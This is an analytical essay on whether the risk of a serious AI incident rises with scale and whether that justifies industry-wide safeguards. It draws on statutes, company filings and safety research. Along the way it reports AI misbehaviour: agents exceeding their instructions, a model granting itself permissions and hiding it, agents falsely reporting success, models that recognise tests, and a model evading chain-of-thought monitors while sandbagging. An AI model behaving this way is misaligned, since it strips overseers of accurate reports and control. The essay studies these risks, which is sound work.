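# Does the risk of a serious AI incident grow with scale, and does that call for industry-wide safeguards?

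## The claim, its terms and the argument for collective safeguards

AI firms are companies that train general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, and offer them to the public or other businesses. People often argue that as these firms scale up, the chance that one of them causes a serious harmful event rises. Because each firm's own precautions will fall short, they argue, society needs safeguards that bind or serve the whole industry. These might be common safety standards, outside inspection, limits on the pace of development or a shared fund to pay for damage.

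Much of the argument may be right, but "scale" and "risk" each have several meanings, and the evidence differs for each. Even if the risk grows with scale, concluding that safeguards should be industry-wide requires a further premise about who bears the harm.

Part of the claim now appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the San Francisco maker of the Claude models filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company doing this has to disclose what might hurt the investment. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSAT, Anthropic said its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents". This concern is about speed more than size, since a firm's models could develop faster than its safeguards even if its staff and customer numbers stayed the same.

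The passage is weak evidence for the claim. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's sentence is also conditional and gives no probability. The company did devote 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. This may reflect more than routine caution, though one comparison cannot show much.

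### What counts as a serious event

AI harm can mean anything from a chatbot's bad advice to thousands of deaths, so the claim needs a threshold. California set one in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose effective date is January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Frontier models are among the most capable, and the law identifies them by the amount of computation used to train them.

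The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The legislature excluded harm from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

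A serious event is a single incident to which an AI firm's model or conduct materially contributes, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss. This definition keeps California's thresholds but drops its list of conduct, because the claim about scale concerns large harm however it is caused. If an agent wiped a hospital network's records during a routine, supervised upgrade, the incident might fall outside the statute but would still be the kind people fear. Twenty thousand separate frauds of $100,000 each would total $2 billion, but they would not make a serious event unless one shared fault produced them all. Harm to an institution, such as a court or an election, counts only to the extent that it results in injuries or property loss. This is a real gap in the definition, and the statute provides no measure of institutional harm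 that could fill it.

The exact number of people in the threshold does not mean much. An earlier California Assembly analysis gives it as more than 100, but the version the Assembly was analysing by September 2025 had 50, with the $1 billion figure unchanged. The number has since come into some use outside the state. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June to advise governments, recommends a definition in line with California's.

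Both texts also use a looser term, "critical safety incident", for what a developer must report. Under SB 53, this includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no harm follows, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) only if someone dies or is injured, while Anthropic would count the theft by itself. The number of reports would therefore give little direct evidence of how many serious events had occurred.

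### Control incidents

Many of the AI incidents that firms disclosed in 2026 are of another kind, in which agents, models equipped with tools so that they can act on their own, do things their operators never asked for. In October, three American agencies published a definition: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The agencies write "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", because an executive order told federal bodies to use that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*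 reports. The phrase does not imply that the systems are smarter than people.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary security breach, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts an outsider or moves machinery without permission may qualify.

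The definition sets no minimum level of harm. A control incident "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further can cause one without harming anyone. The agencies leave a severity scale to future work. They also add a category for near-misses, where an incident was a foreseeable or imminent danger but did not happen.

A serious event can also happen without a control incident. If a person asks a model for help with a weapon, the model helps and 60 people die, the event is serious, but it isn't a control incident because the model followed its instructions. The agencies also treat an agent as following instructions when an attacker hijacks it through prompt injection, by planting hostile commands in text that the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief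 operating officer of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot. These exclusions make sense for an agency trying to learn why agents depart from their orders, but they leave out some of the likelier routes to a serious event. Using a rising count of control incidents to estimate the chance of such an event also requires some idea of how often those incidents lead to large harm.

### Four kinds of scale

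*Capability scale* is how much a firm's models can do. It usually rises with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it affects how much damage one failure could cause. For example, a model that cannot write working attack code cannot be used to write code that brings down a power grid.

*Exposure* is how much the models are used, counted in queries answered, agent runs started and hours of autonomous work. More use means more occasions for something to go wrong, even if the model never changes. The firm's internal use counts too, since a model can be used extensively before any customer has access to it. The agencies' definition covers incidents during development and evaluation, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

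*Organisational scale* is the size of the firm, measured in staff, revenue, assets and projects. It is hard to guess even whether a larger firm is more or less likely to have a serious incident. It can afford overnight security staff, but a warning raised in one department may not reach another.

The *number of firms* affects the public's risk even if it doesn't change the risk at any one firm. If ten firms each have an independent 1% chance of a serious event in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. Newcomers may also be less careful, or may catch up with the leading firms. California's legislature stated, in text archived by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

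In a boom all four tend to rise together, which is probably why people speak of them as one thing, but they can easily change separately. A merger creates a larger organisation but reduces the number of firms. A company that keeps last year's model and signs up ten times as many customers increases its exposure but not its capability. The phrase "at scale" adds to the confusion. When Anthropic warned investors of systems that take harmful actions "at scale", it meant how widely the harm spreads, which is different from all four.

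### Three ways for risk to grow

"Risk" can refer to three different measures. The *failure rate* is the chance that a single use leads to a specified kind of failure. The *yearly chance* is the probability that a firm causes at least one serious event in a year. *Expected loss* is the expected frequency of events multiplied by their average cost.

Suppose a firm's agents complete 1 million runs in a year and fail harmfully once in every 100,000 runs, which gives 10 expected failures. The next year, the firm halves its failure rate, but use grows tenfold. It should now expect 50 failures, five times as many, even though each run is safer. The break-even condition is that the failure rate falls by the same factor as use grows, so the firm would have needed a tenfold cut to keep expected failures at 10.

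Suppose also that each harmful failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a serious event, independently of the others, and that better containment reduces the average loss from such an event.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one serious event | about 0.1% | about 0.5% |
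| Average loss per serious event | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss from serious events | $10 million | $7.5 million |

The failure rate has halved, the yearly chance of a serious event has risen about fivefold, and the expected loss has fallen by a quarter. The firm's spokesman, a worried neighbour and an insurer could each accurately cite a different line of this table and disagree about whether the firm has become more dangerous.

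The usual claim is about the yearly chance of a serious incident, and so is Anthropic's remark about likelihood. Separately, according to CBS News, the company said in the filing that the consequences of "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that goes against what people intended, could grow worse as models gain autonomy. Severity could increase in this way even if incidents became rarer.

### The argument in five steps

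With the terms fixed, the argument for collective safeguards looks like this:

1. A firm's yearly chance of causing a serious event rises with scale.
2. The firm's own safeguards do not fully offset the rise.
3. Part of the harm from a serious event falls on people or firms other than the one that caused it. Economists call this part an external cost.
4. A firm acting alone therefore does too little to prevent such events.
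5. So safeguards should be collective: they should bind or serve the whole industry.

It has no obvious single author. Statutes, company filings and policy papers supply pieces of it, often with a step missing.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Step 1 is best read as a claim about what would happen if the firm's precautions stayed the same, and step 2 as a claim about how far new precautions would offset the added risk. If the "yearly chance" in step 1 already allowed for every new safeguard, step 2 would be redundant. Evidence could refute either step. More capable models might follow instructions so much more reliably that the failure rate falls faster than use grows, or a firm's safety work might improve along with its revenue. Each kind of scale also needs its own evidence, because a finding about exposure does not show whether risk grows with the size of the organisation.

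Steps 3 and 4 are the economic steps. Step 3 is hard to dispute for events this large, since most of the injured will own no shares in the firm. Step 4 is less certain. If courts made the firm pay for all the harm it caused, and it had the money, it would have a financial reason to take the right amount of care however large it grew. Growth in risk therefore does not justify collective action by itself. It is not strictly necessary either, because a firm whose risk was flat or falling could still take too little care if others bore most of the damage. Growth makes collective action more urgent, because the same share of uncovered harm then leaves a bigger shortfall in care.

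Step 5 is a policy judgement and the largest jump in the argument. If firms do take too little care, a government could make it easier to win damages from the firm responsible, without any industry-wide scheme. The main reason to go further is that one firm's restraint may achieve little while its rivals carry on. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning: the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that the company's own approach may not fully mitigate. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but wants any further pacing of development to apply across the industry. A rule that binds competitors may also suit the firm asking for it, so the firm's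 request is weak evidence that the rule is needed.

The second half of Anthropic's June framework offers a different reason for collective action. It deals with making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from. No single actor could provide disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure, even if every AI firm took perfect care of its own products.

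California's legislators stopped well short of the strongest form of step 5. They made reporting mandatory and standardised because they considered voluntary reports too inconsistent to protect the public, but they said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They wrote that collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". "Scale" here refers to the size of the risk, and a firm's size is at best a rough guide to that.

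## How more use raises the chance of at least one failure

Exposure has the simplest link to risk of the four kinds of scale, because the link is arithmetic. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance, p, of ending in a harmful failure, and no use affects any other. One use goes well with probability 1 − p. Two uses both go well with probability (1 − p)², and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

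1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, so only the product np matters. That product is also the expected number of failures. A model that fails once in a billion uses gives these results:

| Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | about 63% |
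| 10 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |

A billion uses is a modest number for a popular model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, receives more than 2.5 billion consumer prompts a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per prompt has a 92% chance of happening at least once in a day.

The expected number of failures is close to the chance of at least one only when that number is small. If each of n queries has a probability p of producing a harmful output, the expected number is np. At np = 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%, which is close to 10%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation in a footnote for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gives the chance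 of at least one as approximately np, which is 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days bring two or more and about 37% of days bring none.

The slip doesn't affect the paper's results, but the distinction matters for the argument about scale. The expected number of failures rises in proportion to use, while the chance of at least one levels off as it approaches 100%. Once a kind of failure is almost certain to happen this year, more use makes it more frequent but barely raises the chance that it happens at all. Growth therefore raises the yearly chance most for failures that are still rare across a firm's whole operation. As far as anyone knows, serious events are still that rare.

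### Break-even in practice

The break-even condition is that when use grows by a factor of g, the failure rate falls from p to p/g, a cut of 1 − 1/g. This keeps np constant, so the chance of at least one failure barely changes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's weekly users: 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026. If each person's use had stayed the same, only a one-third cut in the failure rate would have been needed to keep the expected number of failures from rising. But use per person probably rose too. OpenAI removed the limits on text messages for free accounts as the service passed a billion weekly users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Someone who gives an agent a day's programming also creates many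 more chances for failure than someone who asks for a recipe.

Anthropic seems to have needed a much larger cut in its failure rate, although revenue is the only public measure of how much its use grew. Anthropic was on track for a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*, which cites Reuters. The company left the run-rate figure blank in its October filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but it can be estimated from the revenue the company reported. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33 billion over the first nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The third quarter therefore brought in about $16.7 billion, or $67 billion a year, which is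 more than seven times the figure for the end of 2025. If use grew as fast, the failure rate had to fall by more than 85% to keep the chance of at least one failure from rising.

Revenue is a rough proxy for use. Lower prices hide growth in use, and a shift to more expensive models exaggerates it. Anthropic's own use of its models brings in no revenue. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and according to Mint, this probably includes rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. The sevenfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though even then the required cut would be over 70%.

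Firms might manage cuts of this size. Commercial aviation has lowered its accident rate for decades while flights multiplied. Asianet Newsable reports that the upgraded GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses containing factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's internal tests on difficult financial, medical and legal questions. If that improvement carried over to ordinary conversations, it would more than offset ChatGPT's growth in users.

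Data from live conversations are less encouraging. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how often four successive OpenAI models broke content rules in real ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the earliest model with the latest.

| Disallowed content, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
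|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 11.4 | down 63% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 15.9 | down 55% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 3.7 | down 34% |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 110.2 | 1.6 times as high |
| Violence | 7.7 | 13.7 | 1.8 times as high |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 63.4 | 2.0 times as high |
| Hate | 11.4 | 39.0 | 3.4 times as high |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 12.3 | 5.1 times as high |
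| Extremism | 0.1 | 4.6 | much higher, from very few cases |

ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 700 million in July 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, so the rate of failing replies had to fall by a little over a fifth to keep their number from growing. The rate fell by more than that in three of the nine categories. It rose in the other six, so the number of failing replies in those categories probably grew faster than use did.

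These rates depend on what people ask for as well as on the model, and they often varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. The researchers also left out business customers and coding agents, and none of the categories amounts to a serious event. Still, the figures are evidence against assuming that newer models automatically fail less often, and they are a reason to check the break-even condition separately for each kind of failure.

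### What a clean test record can show

A firm might try to avoid this uncertainty by testing a model until it is confident that the failure rate is low enough. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate when a model passes every test. If a model has failure rate p, the probability that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

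A million clean tests therefore show only that the model fails less than three times in a million. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, there could still be up to 7,500 failures daily. Ruling out failures that must never happen takes even more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of even one failure over the next N uses is below 1%, a firm must show that p is below 0.01/N, which takes 300N clean tests, or 300 for every expected use.

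This limit applies to one of the more realistic tests available. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the chance of it appearing is about 9.5%.

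The researchers reported a threshold of about 1 in 35,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour in live traffic, based on a sample of about 700,000 items. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for that sample. They set a more cautious threshold because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new problem only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a failure just below their threshold would still happen about 70,000 times a day.

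The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In what the team calls calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments. Conventional safety tests resemble real use even less. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests from transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each set of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use, in which case more tests of the same kind add little.

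### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Their method starts with a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a request for a poison recipe once in 1,000 tries, the request has an elicitation probability of about 0.001, and a single test would almost always record a pass.

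From these probabilities the researchers define two measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, or roughly how well the best attempt will work. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer is bad when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the repeated-use formula. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query works reliably, because small probabilities add up. The researchers observed this in their experiments.

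A small test will probably miss the most dangerous queries in a large deployment, so the researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the highest ones fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

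As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose that 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with this tenfold increase in queries, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. So 1 in 10,000 queries would have a probability above about 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 would have one above about 1.7%. A firm that tested 1,000 queries and found that the most effective one worked about once in 10,000 tries should therefore expect the most effective of 100,000 queries to work about once in 60 tries.

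To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider set of trials, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a firm to release a model it should hold back.

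The forecasts are useful as an early warning but too coarse to show whether the failure rate has fallen enough to offset growth in use. If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is accurate to within a factor of 10, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The cuts needed to offset recent growth were factors of about 1.5 and 7, which are too small to detect with that margin of error.

The experiments also only covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion takes more than six. The researchers expect the line to continue that far but lacked the resources to check. They kept the mix of queries the same in the test and the deployment, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. In most of the trials, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate this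 without generating thousands of answers. This measure excludes other ways of giving the same instructions.

### Measuring rare outputs directly

Angell and colleagues address this last weakness in their 2026 tail-risk paper. They first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training, and generated 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

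Generating 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, which made harmful answers common enough to study. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely to write a particular answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate, and it matched the results of sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

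Their most important finding for the scale argument is that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways can change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite the requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The repeated-use formula still works if p is the average across all requests, but a few unlucky phrasings may account for most of that average. More users bring more phrasings, so a larger deployment is also more likely to include the worst ones.

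These probabilities apply to openly harmful requests, so multiplying them by ChatGPT's daily traffic would greatly overstate the number of harmful answers. The models were also small, answered in a single turn and did no extended reasoning. An automated judge, which can make mistakes, decided what counted as harmful. The technique requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

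*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those replies are very long, and 10% of the very long ones are extreme, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an extreme reply. The researchers can estimate each stage from a small sample, and they applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But for those two models they measured only excessively long output, on artificial prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Nobody has yet published a comparable figure for a frontier agent doing something seriously harmful in ordinary work.

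### When failures share a cause

The reasoning so far assumes that a failure in one use doesn't make failures in other uses more likely. This assumption easily breaks down for copies of the same model, because they have the same weights and often the same instructions. A situation that causes one copy to fail may cause them all to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one shared fault produces many failures at once.

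Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, and each failure costs $2 million. The agents might fail independently, or they might be perfectly correlated, so that all fail or none do. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple model of the cases in between, in which the agents all share one outcome with some fixed probability and otherwise act independently. In the middle column, that probability is 10%.

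| | Independent | 10% shared | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 57% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every column. Correlation makes days with any failure much rarer, so the repeated-use formula overstates the chance of at least one. But assuming independence understates the chance of a serious event. Losing more than $1 billion takes over 500 failures at once, which independent agents will practically never produce but perfectly correlated agents produce on one day in 1,000. A firm with correlated agents could therefore go years without a failure and still be more dangerous than a firm with independent agents.

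A larger deployment of perfectly correlated agents can raise the chance of a serious event without raising the chance of a failure. If 400 such agents fail together, the loss is $800 million. With 600, the loss is $1.2 billion, which is a serious event under the definition used here, although the fault is no more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about banks and markets, where a fleet of agents can exceed an institution's tolerance for loss even if each agent looks acceptable alone. But when agents share a model, a single repair can protect every copy.

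Experiments suggest that real agents' failures are far from independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), pairs of agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of their assigned missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The same pattern appeared in agents that never saw each other's work, so errors passing between agents cannot fully explain it. Some of the shared failures may have occurred because certain missions were hard for any agent, rather than because of a hidden fault in the model. Repairing the model might not prevent those failures.

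Buying from several suppliers helps less than it might seem, because pairs of agents from different vendors also failed together more often than chance would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Agents can also fail together because they communicate, as some did in the incidents of 2026. The number of firms is therefore a poor measure of how many independent chances of failure the public faces. The previous section's calculation for ten independent firms would need adjusting if their models shared weaknesses.

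### From a harmful output to a serious event

Nearly all of this evidence concerns bad outputs, and a bad output by itself kills nobody. For a serious event to happen, someone has to act on the output, the safeguards have to miss it, and the damage has to grow very large before anyone stops it. The chance of a serious event is therefore the chance of a bad output multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

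| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Running chance per use |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces a harmful output | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| A person or an agent acts on it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Permissions, filters and monitors fail to block it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Nobody notices and reverses it in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| The harm passes the threshold for a serious event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

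The objection is right about the level of risk. At 2.5 billion uses a day, this model would produce 2,500 harmful outputs daily but only about a 0.9% chance of a serious event in a year. The chain gives less support to the idea that growth is harmless, because the yearly chance rises to nearly 9% if use rises tenfold and the steps stay the same. But a tenfold improvement at any one step would offset that growth. The firm also gets plenty of warning, since there are about 100 million harmful outputs for each serious event. If it investigates them, it can repair faults before every step in the chain fails.

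There is some evidence that later steps stop errors. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, a 2026 study of 16 models, describes agents that repeat an action without checking whether the first attempt worked. Sometimes this does no harm, because the software refuses the duplicate or the repetition changes nothing. But agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs without added hazards, and in 61.4% of runs with several hazards at once. A false report of success weakens the fourth step, because a supervisor who believes the job is done has little reason to look for damage.

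Hazards can also interact. In runs with several hazards, 18.9% of the failures did not appear in any matching single-hazard run. A firm that tested each hazard separately would have missed these failures, and the numbers in its chain would have been too low.

The third step may be the most fragile, because firms often use one AI model to monitor another. The figures in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* imply that when one agent failed, its partner on the same model also failed at least 90% of the time. Those agents were carrying out missions, not monitoring each other, so the result may not apply to monitoring. If it did, and the safeguards in the example missed 90% of harmful actions instead of 1%, the yearly chance of a serious event would rise from 0.9% to about 56% with no increase in use.

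## Whether more capable models are more or less dangerous

AI firms replace their leading models every few months, and each replacement changes the risk of a single use. The calculation of risk over repeated use leaves this out because it assumes the model stays the same. A newer model may follow instructions more reliably than its predecessor but do more damage when it fails to follow them. Splitting the risk of a single use into four factors makes it easier to see which effect is larger.

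*Tendency* is how often the model attempts something harmful when it has the means, whether unprompted or at a user's request. *Ability* is how often such an attempt succeeds. *Access* is the share of uses in which the model has the tools, permissions and connections the harm requires. *Damage* is how much harm a successful attempt does.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected harm of one use. Replacing the average damage with the chance that the damage passes the threshold gives the chance of a serious event instead. The numbers below are invented.

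| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, less access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the access needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts harm, given access | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Succeeds, given an attempt | 1 in 50 | 2 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| Harm passes the threshold, given success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of a serious event per use | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |

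The newer model attempts harm a quarter as often as the older one but is ten times as dangerous per use, because its attempts succeed 20 times as often and are twice as likely to pass the threshold. The firm could return risk to the old level by granting the necessary access in a tenth as many uses. Customers would probably object, since agents need access to do useful work.

If access stays the same, risk breaks even only when the tendency falls by the same factor as ability and damage together rise, which is 40 in this example. If the older model could not do the harm at all, its risk was zero, so any tendency above zero in the newer model increases the risk.

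Anthropic reasons similarly about sabotage, in which a model uses its position inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company considers such harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review all their work. It considers the harm highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood then also depends on the extent to which the models have dangerous goals and how closely people monitor them.

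Anthropic expects that models as capable as its own research scientists would routinely work with very little oversight. If so, more capable models would also have more access, because people hand more work to a model that does it well.

### Better aligned and riskier at once

Developers call a model aligned when it does what they and its users intend, so a better-aligned model has a lower tendency to cause harm. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The company described it as its best-aligned model to date, but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

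Anthropic compared more capable models to experienced mountain guides. Experienced guides are more careful than beginners, but clients hire them for more dangerous climbs, and the added danger can cancel out the added care. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that people will probably give a more capable model more important tasks and supervise it less, so its rarer mistakes will matter more.

The comparison shows that both judgements can be true, but it doesn't show that risk has to rise, because climbers can hire a better guide and still take the easy route.

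The failures that Anthropic described were minor and seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to delete some files but forgot to supply the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. In another, the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then disguised what it had done. Anthropic was fairly confident that these were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than to pursue a hidden goal. That is somewhat reassuring about the model's tendencies, but the same behavior could cause serious damage in a model that controls important systems.

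OpenAI reported a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

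Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Astra has more control over these notes than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, the company's monitors did not catch it. This shows that a safeguard can weaken as models become more capable, though people had instructed Astra to evade the monitors in these tests, and it might not do so unprompted.

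### How fast ability has grown

Some of the clearest evidence on ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and gave AI agents the goal of taking administrative control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

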